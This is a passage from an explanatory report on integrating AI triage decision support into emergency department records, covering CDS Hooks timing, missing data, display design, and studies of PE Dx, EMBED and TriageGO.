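| patient-view | A user opens the chart | 6, under ballot | Summary of the patient's history |
| encounter-start | The visit begins | 1 | Collecting history before triage |
| order-select | A clinician starts choosing an order | 4 | Treatment advice |
| order-sign | A clinician is about to sign an order | 6, under ballot | Final check of a drug or test |
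| encounter-discharge | The patient is about to leave | 3 | Check before the patient goes home |

None of these hooks matches the moment between recording the vital signs and assigning the acuity level. The other hooks named in HL7's *IP Review*, which include booking an appointment and refilling a prescription, don't match it either. The patient-view hook runs whenever anyone opens the chart, so it would call an acuity tool many times during a visit, often with no new data.

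The closest hook is encounter-start, which runs at admission or check-in. HL7 still asks software makers in *Encounter Start* when a visit begins and which users the hook should run for. HL7 also says one visit can have several starts, such as the patient's arrival and the first meeting with a clinician. A hospital could in principle treat the start of triage as one of them, but the nurse would not yet have measured anything.

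Waiting for the visit's status to change to "triaged" does not help either, because HL7 defines that status as meaning that someone has already assessed the patient's priority. A tool that waits for it can check the nurse's decision but runs too late to inform it.

*Proposed Hooks*, a page on the project's wiki, lists better hooks for a new or changed complaint, for a new observation, and for when a user creates or updates triage status (triage-update). These are short proposals, and triage-update might still run too late, depending on how an EMR defines triage status. The observation hook fits best if it runs when the nurse saves the whole set of vital signs. If it ran after each value, the nurse could receive five estimates in a row for one patient.

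HL7 allows anyone to define a new hook, so a hospital and its EMR vendor can create one for the moment the nurse saves the vital signs. The vendor has to build it, and the tool's developer may have to adapt the tool to a different private hook at the next hospital. A buyer told that a triage product "supports CDS Hooks" should therefore ask which hook it uses and whether the hospital's EMR can call it.

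### How quickly must the answer arrive?

CDS Hooks recommends that services respond in about 500 milliseconds. An earlier draft required this, but kpshek (2018), in *docs / PR #369 Clarify statements around CDS Service perf*, proposed dropping the requirement because it was not feasible in every situation. HL7's guide for checking a patient's insurance coverage requires services to return their cards within 5 seconds in 95% of cases.

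A 5-second response is slow at triage if the nurse has to wait for it. In the earlier example of one nurse, 10 arrivals an hour and a 4-minute triage, a 5-second pause for every patient raises the average wait for triage from 8 minutes to about 8.7. A half-second pause adds only about 4 seconds. Even a tool that met the insurance limit exactly would take longer than 5 seconds for 12 of the 240 patients who arrive each day.

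A simple risk model takes almost no time to calculate, but fetching its data takes longer. If a service makes six requests to the EMR one after another and each takes 100 milliseconds, retrieval alone takes 600 milliseconds. CDS Hooks therefore lets a service list the data it needs in advance, so that the EMR can include them in the first call, which HL7 calls prefetch. A distant server can add more delay. Zhang, Guo and Gong (2026), in *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support*, note that cloud services may introduce network delay and require the hospital to send patient data off site. Language models are also much slower than simple risk models, as a later section discusses.

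A hospital can require that the nurse be able to choose a triage level and save the form at any time, whether or not the tool has responded. The tool should aim to respond within half a second, and the EMR should stop waiting after a fixed limit. About two seconds seems reasonable for that limit, but this is a judgment, and no trial has tested it at a triage desk.

An answer that arrives after the limit may still be useful if it points to a danger the nurse missed. But by then the next patient may be on the screen, and advice about one patient must never appear on another's form, so the EMR should attach a late answer to the right patient's entry on the tracking board.

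### Missing and late data

For example, a model might give the woman a weighted sum of −3, which corresponds to a risk of about 5%, and add 1.5 if her oxygen saturation is below 92%. If the nurse records a saturation of 90%, the sum rises to −1.5 and the risk to 18%. If the nurse has not measured it yet and the software fills in a normal value, the screen shows 5%. With an alert threshold of 10%, the nurse would then get no warning, even if the woman's saturation is actually 90%.

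CDS Hooks lets the service tell whether the EMR searched for a value and found none or never searched for it. If the EMR searched and found nothing, it sends the item marked as empty. If it could not or did not search, it leaves the item out, and the service can try to fetch it. If the service cannot get data it requires, HL7 says it must return an error instead of a card.

If the EMR shows no advice, the nurse may not be able to tell whether the patient is at low risk, a measurement is missing or the service has crashed. A service with no advice to give returns an empty list, so an EMR that displays only warnings will show nothing. It will probably also show nothing after an error. The tool therefore needs to show a status for each case, such as "not calculated: no oxygen saturation". The hospital and the developer also have to agree which items the model can do without. A missing temperature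 may matter little for chest discomfort, while a missing blood pressure should probably stop the calculation.

Vital signs can also arrive late. Suppose the nurse measures the woman's blood pressure at 14:02, notes it on paper and types it in at 14:20 together with readings from three other patients. A model that runs at 14:05 will not have the reading. HL7's FHIR standard gives each observation two times, one for when the measurement applied (here 14:02) and one for when the record made it available (here 14:20). But if the form fills in the current time as the time of measurement and nobody corrects it, the reading will look as if it was taken at 14:20.

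A deterioration alert should use the measurement time to put readings in the right order and show how old the latest one is. Testing a model on past visits requires the time each reading became available. A test that assumes the blood pressure was available at 14:02 gives the model that reading 18 minutes earlier than it would have had it in use.

Advice also goes out of date. When the late blood pressure arrives, the estimate made without it should disappear or change. HL7 recommends that EMRs remove old cards when the same service runs again, but this works only if the new measurement triggers another run. An earlier draft required the EMR to supply the most current data available to the user. In *May 2018 Ballot Comment 19*, bvdh (2018), writing for the equipment maker Philips, asked whether that was possible, since the record can change while a service is calculating. The published version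 still lists decisions based on outdated data as a safety risk, and HL7 asks software makers how to balance that risk against speed. Meanwhile, every estimate should appear with the time of the newest measurement.

The complaint poses a different problem because nurses often type it as free text. "Chest discomfort", "CP" and "tight chest" may describe the same symptom, so the software has to convert them for a model that accepts only fixed categories. If it files the woman under "generally unwell", the model may lose its most informative input. A pick list avoids the conversion but takes the nurse longer and may have no entry for a vague complaint. A reasonable compromise is to let the nurse type freely and show the category the software chose, so that errors are easy to spot.

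### Data written after the decision

Information from later in a visit, such as the troponin result mentioned earlier, can inflate a model's measured performance and is not always easy to spot. If a physician adds heart failure to the woman's problem list at 18:00, a model trained on her visit will treat the diagnosis as known at 14:00 unless the developer checks the time of that entry.

Zhang and colleagues tested language models on 2,083 emergency visits. They gave the models the first vital signs, which a triage nurse would have had, but took the patient's history from discharge notes, which hospital staff write at the end of a stay. They kept only the paragraph on the present illness, which reduces the leak of later information into the test. But a clinician with hours of further information wrote that paragraph, and it is probably fuller and better organised than a triage note. After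 further training on such cases, one small model matched the recorded triage level in 66% of visits, up from 48%. This suggests the training helped, but it is a poor estimate of how the model would do with the few words a nurse types.

The selection of patients also limits the result. Of these visits, 54% were level 1 or 2, compared with 18% in the Californian data described earlier, probably because patients who go home from the emergency department seldom have a full discharge note. The team also excluded patients marked as having died, some of whom are among the patients a triage tool most needs to identify.

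The most reliable safeguard is to store a copy of each input when the model runs, so that the hospital can later test the model on the data that was available at that moment. For past visits without such copies, the developer has to use the time each item entered the record and leave out any item whose time is unknown.

### Unknown and mistaken identity

An ambulance may bring in an unconscious patient with no identification. Staff still need a record, so they register a temporary name and often a default date of birth. HL7's admission message allows for patients whose name is unknown, and version 2 has a field to mark the identity as unknown. HL7's *Identity Reliability Code* adds codes for a false name and for a default address or date of birth.

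These warnings can be lost before they reach the tool. FHIR had no field that matched the unknown-identity mark, according to a change request that HL7's committee accepted. HL7's *Patient's/person's identity is known/unknown* (2026) now provides the codes, but only as a draft. If an interface drops the mark, a default birth date of 1 January 1900 makes the patient 126 years old in the model's input, and a default of 1 January 2000 turns an elderly patient into a young adult. The tool should treat a default date as a missing age, or use the nurse's estimate.

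A wrong match is harder to detect. If the clerk selects another woman with the same name, the tool will retrieve the wrong diagnoses and may produce a confident estimate from them. SMART and CDS Hooks tell the tool which patient's chart is open, so the nurse can't pick someone else in a second program, but they also pass on the clerk's mistake. Showing the main items behind an estimate may help, because a nurse who reads "previous kidney transplant" can ask the patient about it. When staff correct the match, the software has to withdraw the old advice and run the model again.

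A patient's history may also exist where the tool cannot reach it. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *From 911 to Hospital*, list incompatible health record systems among the problems that can arise when ambulance crews hand over a patient. The crew's blood pressure readings may then reach the triage nurse only by word of mouth. A tool that has only the first hospital reading will miss a drop in blood pressure that began in the ambulance, unless the nurse has time to type in the earlier value.

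### When the tool or the whole record is down

Even a small failure can slow triage if the software handles it badly. If the outside service stops responding and the EMR waits 30 seconds for it each time, the tool delays every patient more than it did when it was working. The EMR should stop calling the service after a few failures, tell staff that advice is unavailable and try again in the background. A dashboard that loses its data feed can mislead staff by showing the last known values as though they were current, so it should show when it was last updated and blank its estimates once they are too old.

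The whole EMR can also fail for a long time. In May 2024, a ransomware attack, in which criminals disable computer systems and demand payment, hit Ascension, a US chain of about 140 hospitals. Staff lost access to the EMR for weeks and worked on paper, and several hospitals diverted ambulances. Two months later, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, including many in hospitals.

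Diverted ambulances take their patients to neighbouring hospitals, where the surge can make a tool cause longer delays. In the one-nurse example, 15% more arrivals raise the average wait for triage from 8 minutes to about 13. If the tool also adds 30 seconds to each triage, the wait reaches 28 minutes. The charge nurse should therefore be able to switch the tool off for a shift without calling the vendor. Some of the extra patients will also have their history in the other hospital's record, where the tool can't read it, so the model's estimates for them will be less reliable just when the department is busiest.

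For a full outage, the department needs paper triage forms that follow its usual scale, a manual substitute for the tracking board, and nurses who can assign a level without the tool's advice. Regular practice matters, because a nurse who joined after the tool arrived may never have worked without it.

When the EMR comes back after an outage, staff type in the paper assessments and delayed messages arrive in bulk, and each one may trigger the model. The tool could then issue dozens of urgent alerts about patients who went home hours ago. Before alerting anyone, it should check when the measurements were taken and whether the visit is still open. The hospital should also mark visits from the outage so that nobody later counts them as cases in which a nurse saw the advice and ignored it.

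## What should the screen show, to whom and when?

Once advice can reach the triage form, the hospital has to decide what the nurse sees and when. The same risk estimate can appear as a percentage, a colour or a recommended triage level, with or without reasons. Much of the evidence comes from other clinicians making slower decisions, because few researchers have compared these options at a triage desk.

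### Before or after the nurse chooses a level

A nurse who reads "level 3" before assessing the woman with chest discomfort may look less hard for signs that she belongs at level 2. This is anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first information one receives. In *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), eye specialists spent less time on images that software had labelled green, although they knew it checked only a limited number of signs. One remedy is to hide the software's assessment until clinicians have made their own.

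In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested that remedy with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Some saw the AI's estimates from the start, while others had to enter a provisional diagnosis first. Those who entered a diagnosis first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right, and rarely changed their answers when it disagreed. They took no longer to complete the task. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but seeing its advice first improved their accuracy only marginally because they also accepted some of its mistakes. For critical or life-threatening findings, the order made very little difference.

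*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial of AI help with diagnosis, compared showing clinicians the AI's opinion before and after they formed their own. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they saw the AI's opinion second and 85% when they saw it first. That 3-point difference between the two orders could be chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. The AI alone scored 87%, so clinicians in this trial risked little by following it.

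Whether the screen should show the tool's triage level before or after nurses choose their own depends on which is more often right when the two differ. As an invented example, take 100 patients for whom either the nurse or the tool has the right level, but not both. Suppose nurses adopt the tool's level for half of these patients if they see it first, and for a fifth if they see it afterwards. If the tool is right for 60 of the patients, nurses end up with the right level for 50 when they see the advice first and 44 when they see it afterwards. If the tool is right for only 40, the results are 50 and 56. The example assumes that nurses follow good and bad advice equally often. Nurses who can tell good advice from bad would do better with either order.

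A hospital does not know these numbers when it installs a tool. To begin with, it seems safer to ask for the nurse's own triage level, show the advice a moment later and let the nurse change the level before saving. The model can still run as soon as the vital signs are in, so nobody has to wait for it. If the hospital later finds that the tool is usually right when it disagrees with the nurse, it can show the advice earlier.

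### Where the advice appears and what form it takes

Advice for the triage nurse belongs on the triage form, as explained earlier, but a second screen can suit staff who watch many patients at once. *Applying a Human-Centered Design to Develop a Patient Prioritization Tool* describes a children's emergency department where suggestions about whom to see next appear on a screen beside the existing patient software. Staff don't have to reenter data or compare complaints and waiting times themselves. The designers expect shorter waits, but they had not done the usual final usability evaluation because clinicians wanted the tool quickly.

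Watching people work is an easy way to find the right place for advice. *Integrating Clinical Decision Support Into Electronic Health Record Systems* describes a team that met emergency department staff and then shadowed an attending physician, a resident, a physician assistant and a nurse before adding a tool for blood clots in the lungs to the record.

The form of the advice also matters. *Quality Improvement in Pediatric Head Trauma with PECARN Rules Implementation*, a report on a tool that helps decide which injured children need a CT scan, cites a review of 70 studies of decision support. The review linked success to four features. The advice came automatically as part of the work, at the time of the decision and from a computer, and it recommended an action instead of only assessing the patient. For example, a screen could recommend "Level 2" or "ECG now" instead of only showing "Risk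 of critical illness 18%". "ECG now" may be more useful than "Level 2" for the woman with chest discomfort because it gets her the test whatever her level.

A recommendation can be wrong. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and asked them to choose fluids and drugs to support blood pressure. A panel of five experts had rated every possible choice. The AI showed each physician one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid.

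| What the physician saw | Optimal decisions | Optimal decisions if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw one recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid, even though the recommendation was usually not optimal. When it was poor, they tended to choose a treatment close to it, and these choices were optimal far more often than more distant ones. Several physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient. However, no format was significantly better than no advice.

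A triage nurse could adapt a poor recommendation in the same way, by choosing a triage level one higher or lower. But the physicians took a median of 106 seconds per case, and a nurse with patients waiting may not have that long. The experiment also did not test a probability shown on its own.

The probability is still worth showing because the recommended level alone can exaggerate or hide differences in risk. If the tool recommends level 2 above a risk of 10%, patients at 9.8% and 10.2% get different levels, while patients at 11% and 60% get the same one. The charge nurse could use the percentages to decide whom to recheck first within a level. Some clinicians also prefer to weigh AI output alongside their own assessment. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of AI treatment advice, those who found the tool most useful did this. A sensible triage display would therefore show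 the recommended level in large type and the probability in small type beside it.

### Should the tool give its reasons?

A nurse who sees only "level 2" cannot tell whether the tool responded to a real finding or a typing error. Many developers therefore show how much each input contributed to the estimate, usually with Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. SHAP is the software that applies this idea to predictions.

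Suppose a model uses only two items, age and oxygen saturation. The woman is 67 and her saturation is 90%. SHAP calculates the model's estimate with each item present or hidden, replacing hidden items with values from other patients.

| Items included | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2% |
| Age only | 5% |
| Saturation only | 8% |
| Both | 18% |

If the software adds age first, age raises the risk by 3 percentage points and saturation then raises it by 13. If it adds saturation first, saturation raises the risk by 6 points and age then raises it by 10. Neither order is more correct, so each factor's Shapley value is its average across the two orders, which is 6.5 points for age and 9.5 for saturation. The two values add up to the 16-point difference between the woman's estimated risk and the average patient's.

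For a model with *n* items, the value of item *i* is:

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *v*(*S*) is the estimate when the model has only the items in the set *S*, and the sum runs over every set that leaves out *i*. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the items in *S* come before *i*. Ten items have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so software usually uses shortcuts.

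Shapley values describe the model's arithmetic and are easy to overinterpret. The 9.5 points for saturation do not mean that giving the woman oxygen would lower her risk by that much. If her saturation returned to normal, the model's estimate would fall by 13 points, from 18% to 5%, but her actual risk might hardly change, because oxygen does not treat whatever caused the low reading. The values also do not show whether the estimate is right. The bar for saturation would be just as long if a loose finger probe had produced the 90% reading. The values cannot reflect anything the model never received, such as the woman being grey and sweating.

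*Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* warns that SHAP rankings from a small group of patients may change with the sample and apply only to the model used. *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay* notes that untrained clinicians can misinterpret SHAP rankings.

Heart specialists and other staff interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* praised the coloured bars for giving a quick overview. Several did not understand the units until someone explained them, and some wanted to see normal ranges. Some displays show contributions to the weighted sum *z* instead of the probability. On these, the woman's age would contribute about 0.9 and her saturation 1.4, which would mean little to most nurses. The interviews collected opinions, so they do not show that the bars improve decisions.

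Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, has argued that for high-stakes medical decisions developers should use models simple enough to understand directly, instead of explaining a complex one afterwards. *Interpretable detection of left ventricular hypertrophy using commercial ECG features* cites this argument and reports that interpretability need not reduce accuracy, although it relies on SHAP, a method for explaining a model's outputs afterwards. A points score is easier to check at triage because the nurse can add it up. If the hospital uses a complex model, two or three items in plain words, such as "oxygen saturation 90%, age 67", will probably help the nurse more than a chart. The nurse can read them in a second or two and spot a wrong measurement.

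### Confidence, overrides and roles

A risk percentage alone doesn't show how much to trust the estimate. Two patients may both have an estimated risk of 18%, but an estimate based on three measurements and no history deserves less trust than one based on a full set of vital signs and a long history. *SimClinician* (2025), a design for AI support in mental health diagnosis, conveys uncertainty with a gauge with coloured zones and a suggested next step. A Swedish trial in ambulance dispatch, discussed two sections below, also used colours to show confidence.

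Colour is also a risk, since a green label may shorten the assessment, as it did with the eye specialists. A numerical confidence score can mislead too. Fogliato and colleagues warned their radiologists that the AI's confidence might not correspond to real frequencies. Confidence scores also help little when the advice conflicts. One physician in the sepsis experiment wrote, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." At triage, a plain statement of what is missing, such as "no previous records found", is probably more useful than a score because the nurse can act on it.

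Some designers want staff to give a reason when they override advice. In *SimClinician*, users can agree with the AI in one click but must write a short statement to disagree, which is meant to discourage impulsive changes. The reasons also give the hospital information about the tool's errors. The extra time is small. If giving a reason takes five seconds and nurses override one recommendation in five, triage takes an average of one second longer per patient. In the earlier example of one nurse and 10 arrivals an hour, that adds about eight seconds to the average wait.

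The larger drawback is that agreeing with the tool becomes easier than overriding it. A hurried nurse who suspects a heart problem might accept the tool's level 3 just to avoid entering a reason. It might be fairer to require a reason only when the nurse chooses a less urgent level than the tool recommends. A worried nurse could then choose a more urgent level without explaining why, but the rule may also push some patients up a level, so the hospital would have to watch for overtriage.

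Each piece of advice also needs someone responsible for acting on it. Carayon, Brown and colleagues (2019), in *Health IT-Supported Process for Preventing and Managing Venous Thromboembolism (VTE)*, asked hospital staff who was best placed to check each day whether a patient needed treatment to prevent blood clots. Among senior physicians, 48% chose their own group, as did 59% of residents. If a deterioration warning goes to the triage nurse, the charge nurse and the physician, each may assume that someone else is dealing with it.

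Different roles also need different content. The triage nurse needs a triage level or a next step, the charge nurse needs to know who to recheck, and the bed manager needs to know how likely a patient is to be admitted. *Perceived Usability, User Experience, and Technology Acceptance* describes headset displays for cardiac arrest teams that show drug information to nurses and protocol steps to team leaders. Staff rated the displays highly, but the pilot study did not measure whether they improved performance.

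### PE Dx: easy to use and seldom used

High ratings can also be misleading once a tool is in use. The decision support tool PE Dx helps physicians diagnose pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. The condition can kill, but its symptoms are vague, and the woman with chest discomfort could have it. Physicians estimate the risk with a points score called the Wells' criteria. If the score is low, they may be able to rule out a clot with a checklist called PERC, without further tests. Otherwise, they order a D-dimer blood test or a CT scan of the lung arteries.

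Carayon and colleagues designed the tool with methods from human factors, the study of how people interact with their equipment and surroundings at work. They first spoke to 27 clinicians from three emergency departments. To diagnose a clot, physicians had to look in nine places in the EMR and could do so in up to 26 sequences. Six human factors specialists and two clinicians then worked out the design in nine sessions lasting 13.5 hours in total.

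PE Dx is in the emergency department's section of the EMR. It fills in some of the criteria from the record, shows how many points each one is worth and lets the physician correct a value such as the heart rate. PERC appears only if the Wells' score is low, and physicians can stop filling it in as soon as one answer rules out its use. The tool then recommends a next step and writes text for the physician's note.

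To test PE Dx, the team asked 32 emergency physicians, 24 of them residents, to work through five scenarios with it and five with MDCalc, a widely used medical calculator website.

| Measure | MDCalc | PE Dx |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate decisions | 83.8% | 94.4% |
| Time per scenario | 117 seconds | 96 seconds |
| Clicks per scenario | 16.5 | 17.9 |
| Screen elements visited per scenario | 15.5 | 10.2 |
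| Workload, from 1 (low) to 10 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Overall satisfaction, from 1 to 7 | 5.6 | 6.2 |

Physicians made 26 inappropriate decisions out of 160 with MDCalc and 9 out of 160 with PE Dx. They were faster with PE Dx even though they clicked slightly more, so counting clicks is a poor substitute for timing. Carayon, Hoonakker and colleagues attribute the better decisions partly to PE Dx filling in data automatically and recommending the next step (*Application of human factors to improve usability of clinical decision support*).

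Some of the gain may have come from practice, because every physician used MDCalc first. The people who designed PE Dx also ran the test. More importantly, they told the physicians to use the tool, so the simulation could not show whether anyone would open it during a shift.

The University of Wisconsin's hospital introduced PE Dx in its emergency department in December 2018. The researchers later surveyed the department's physicians, and 47 (56%) replied. They rated the tool's usability as highly as in the simulation but seldom used it, according to *Usability of a Human Factors-based Clinical Decision Support in the Emergency Department*, a summary from HIP, a research programme at the university. AHRQ PSNet's *Usability of a human factors-based clinical decision support in the emergency department* lists poor workflow integration among the barriers. A lack of interest does not explain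 the low use, because physicians agreed that diagnosing pulmonary embolism was a major problem and that risk scores could help.

### Four dimensions of workflow integration

Megan Salwei and colleagues interviewed 12 emergency physicians to find out what had gone wrong with PE Dx. They identified 134 passages about what helped or hindered PE Dx's fit with the physicians' work, and grouped them into 25 components. HIP's *Workflow integration analysis of a human factors-based clinical decision support* lists the model's four dimensions, each of which raises a practical question for a triage tool: time, flow, scope of the patient journey, and level.

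Time refers to when the tool gives its advice during the work. Even a good recommendation from PE Dx would be useless if it came after the physician had decided on a scan. Likewise, a triage tool that needs the woman's troponin result would give its advice an hour or more too late, however accurate it is.

Flow is how tasks, information and people move from one step to the next. If the nurse assesses the woman in a cubicle and then types up the findings at a desk, the advice appears on the desk screen after the woman has gone back to the waiting room. The nurse then has to find her again to ask another question. The hospital could fix this without changing the model, by moving the computer to the cubicle or giving the nurse a tablet.

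The scope of the patient journey is the part of the visit that the tool has to support. An acuity tool could cover only triage, but the patient may wait another two hours afterwards. If the patient's acuity level rises because of the tool, someone has to see the change on the tracking board, find a bed and perhaps start an ECG. However well the display fits the triage form, the new level helps the patient only if it changes what happens after triage.

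Level refers to whose work the tool has to fit, whether one person's, a team's or the whole organisation's. Advice that suits the triage nurse may still overload the charge nurse, and a hospital that interviews only triage nurses about the tool will miss this problem.

The model is more useful as a checklist than as a theory of why people use tools. It is based on 12 physicians, and no nurses, who used one tool in one department. The number of passages about a barrier does not show how much it reduced use. *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* summarises a later framework for AI by Salwei and Carayon, which adds decision support, transparency and clinicians' trust as considerations alongside fit with the work.

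### EMBED: a larger test of the same idea

The randomized trial EMBED tested another carefully designed tool that staff had to open themselves. The tool helps emergency physicians start buprenorphine, a drug that relieves opioid withdrawal and cravings and reduces deaths. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *UH3 Project*, the trial's official summary, describes poor usability of health software as a major obstacle to such treatments. If that is the main obstacle, a better tool should lead to more treatment.

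The tool's designers worked with emergency physicians. It has no pop-ups. It offers a diagnostic checklist, a withdrawal score and a script for talking to the patient, and it can prepare the orders, notes, prescription and referral with one click.

In *User centered clinical decision support to implement initiation of buprenorphine*, Melnick, Nath and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 18 groups of emergency departments in five US states to the decision support tool or usual care. Among 5,047 patients with opioid use disorder, physicians started buprenorphine in 12.5% with the tool and 12.0% without it. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.22 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 2.43), so the trial found no clear effect but could not rule out a sizeable benefit or harm.

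Physicians opened the tool for only 261 (9.4%) of the 2,787 patients in the departments that had it, and ordered buprenorphine for 161 (62%) of those 261. Melnick and colleagues calculate that, if the 62% rate held, physicians would have to open the tool for 34% of patients to reach the hoped-for treatment rate of 21%. The 34% is probably too low, because physicians may have opened the tool mostly for patients they already meant to treat. If so, further patients would be less likely to receive the drug.

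The tool may still have helped some physicians start patients on buprenorphine. In the departments that had it, 44.4% of physicians did so at least once, compared with 34.0% elsewhere. Other obstacles remained, including stigma and a shortage of clinics for follow-up care. An earlier study had linked the tool to higher treatment rates by comparing periods before and after its introduction in a single department. The randomized trial did not confirm this, so a hospital should be cautious about a vendor's before-and-after figures from one site.

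An acuity tool has an advantage over PE Dx and EMBED because every patient passes through triage and the software can run without anyone opening it. Nurses will see the result, even if they then ignore it. Automatic advice doesn't have to interrupt them, and a later section discusses when an alert should interrupt.

### Requirements for a triage display

In the table, "tested" means researchers compared the feature with an alternative, though seldom at triage. "Inferred" means the conclusion comes from related evidence or calculation. "Expert opinion" means designers, researchers or clinicians made the recommendation without a comparison to support it.

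| Requirement | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in data that the EMR already holds | PE Dx simulation, together with other features | Tested |
| Give advice automatically, at the time of the decision | Review of 70 decision support studies | Tested |
| Recommend a level or next step, with the probability beside it | The same review supports recommendations; the added probability is a judgment | Inferred |
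| Give one recommendation instead of a list of options to avoid | Sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues | Tested |
| Ask for the nurse's level first until the tool's local accuracy is known | Fogliato and colleagues found less agreement with the AI, right or wrong | Inferred |
| Put the advice on the triage form, with no second login | Time costs of extra steps at triage | Inferred |
| Name two or three main items in plain words | Lets the nurse spot a wrong measurement | Inferred |
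| Show normal ranges if the display includes a chart | Requests in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* | Expert opinion |
| State which data are missing, and avoid a reassuring green | Eye specialists spent less time on green images | Inferred |
| Ask for a reason only when the nurse chooses a less urgent level | Avoids making agreement the easier choice for a worried nurse | Inferred |
| Make one role responsible for each kind of advice | Recommendation by Carayon and colleagues after their staff survey | Expert opinion |
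| Shadow staff before deciding where advice appears | Practice of the team in *Integrating Clinical Decision Support Into Electronic Health Record Systems* | Expert opinion |
| Measure actual use as well as usability ratings | PE Dx survey and EMBED | Inferred |

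## What happened when triage nurses were given AI advice?

Few hospitals have measured whether advice that appears automatically at the triage desk improves triage. The most detailed results are for TriageGO, which three US emergency departments connected to their medical records. UMass Memorial Health and Inspira Health use a competitor called KATE, and Kaiser Permanente is developing its own tool. A hospital in Istanbul has reported a fall in deaths that would be extraordinary if real.

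### How TriageGO reaches a level

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed TriageGO, which the medical device company Radiometer sells. They did so partly because the ESI assigns many patients to its middle level, level 3. *Machine learning and artificial intelligence*, a review that describes an earlier version called e-triage, notes that these patients face long waits and that ESI levels correlate poorly with patients' actual risk. Nurses also disagree about the same patient, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Tool Developed to Assist with Triage in the Emergency Department* (2022). ACEP Now's *Data Driven Approach Yields New Approach for Emergency Department Triage* (2023) argues that decision support helps most at triage, where staff have the least time and information. The software also has little information at that point.

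TriageGO is a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. Each tree sorts patients with a series of questions, such as whether the heart rate is above 110. The developers fit a separate model for each hospital. Each model uses the triage data and the patient's medical problems to estimate the probabilities of critical care, emergency surgery and hospital admission. Levin defines critical care as death in hospital or admission to intensive care. Emergency surgery means any operation in an operating room within 12 hours of the emergency department's decision on where the patient goes next.

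The software then compares these probabilities with thresholds. Levin does not give the values, so the ones in this table are invented.

| Probability | Invented threshold | Recommended level |
|---|---|---|
| Critical care | 25% or more | 1 |
| Critical care or emergency surgery | 6% or more | 2 |
| Admission, if neither rule above applies | 30% or more | 3 |
| Admission, if neither rule above applies | 5% to just under 30% | 4 |
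| Admission, if neither rule above applies | Under 5% | 5 |

Suppose the 67-year-old woman with chest discomfort has a heart rate of 76, which her beta blocker holds down, and an oxygen saturation of 94%. Her record lists diabetes and high blood pressure. The tool might estimate a 4% risk of critical care, a 1% risk of emergency surgery and a 38% chance of admission. It would recommend level 3 and give its main reasons in a short sentence generated from Shapley values. If her saturation were 90%, the tool might estimate an 8% risk of critical care and would recommend level 2.

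The screen prompts the nurse to accept or reject the recommendation. If the woman looks grey and is sweating, which is not in the model's input, the nurse can choose level 2 regardless of the recommendation.

The outcomes a model is trained to predict affect how it ranks this patient. If she has a blocked heart artery, a cardiologist will probably open it in a catheterization laboratory, which is not an operating room. If she then recovers on an ordinary ward, her visit counts only as an admission. A model trained on such visits is unlikely to rank her above someone who needs a bed but can safely wait an hour for it. Visits from hospitals that send these patients to a cardiac intensive care unit would be better training data. She needs the early ECG in either case.

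The tool also changes the meaning of the lower levels. Under the ESI, a young man with a kidney stone who needs blood tests, a scan and a drip is level 3 because he will use several resources. TriageGO may put him at level 4 if he will almost certainly go home afterwards. A hospital that adopts the tool therefore needs its fast track, which treats low-acuity patients, to be able to run those tests.

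### What changed in three departments

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor, Chmura and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2025) studied the introduction of TriageGO at three emergency departments in the Yale New Haven system. It compared the 180 days before each department started using TriageGO with the 180 days after, a total of 174,648 visits.

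| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Critical care patients whom nurses recognised at triage | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| Visits at level 1 or 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Visits at level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Visits at level 4 or 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Median length of stay | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

The first two rows show that nurses recognised more of the critically ill patients while putting a smaller share of all patients in the top two levels than before. The number of patients at those levels hardly changed (22,769 before and 22,721 after), so the nurses seem to have chosen them better rather than simply moving everyone up a level. For every 1,000 patients who went on to need critical care, they recognised 43 more than before but still missed 169.

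AI advice did not improve nurses' recognition of patients who needed emergency surgery. One possible reason is that the need for an operation often becomes clear only on a scan, and vital signs on arrival may be normal.

The mix of patients at each level also changed. *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news report on the study, reports that more older patients moved into the high-acuity group and more young people into the low-acuity group. Breathlessness became more common among high-acuity patients, and chest pain among low-acuity patients. Many people with chest pain have nothing dangerous and benefit from a quicker visit. But the study did not establish how patients fared after leaving the department, so it cannot rule out that some of the downgraded patients were harmed.

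Taylor and colleagues also compared nurses by how often they agreed with the AI. Those who agreed often generally did better than the AI alone, and those who seldom agreed did worse on every measure. A nurse who accepted every recommendation would score the same as the AI, so overruling it must have helped the first group and hurt the second.

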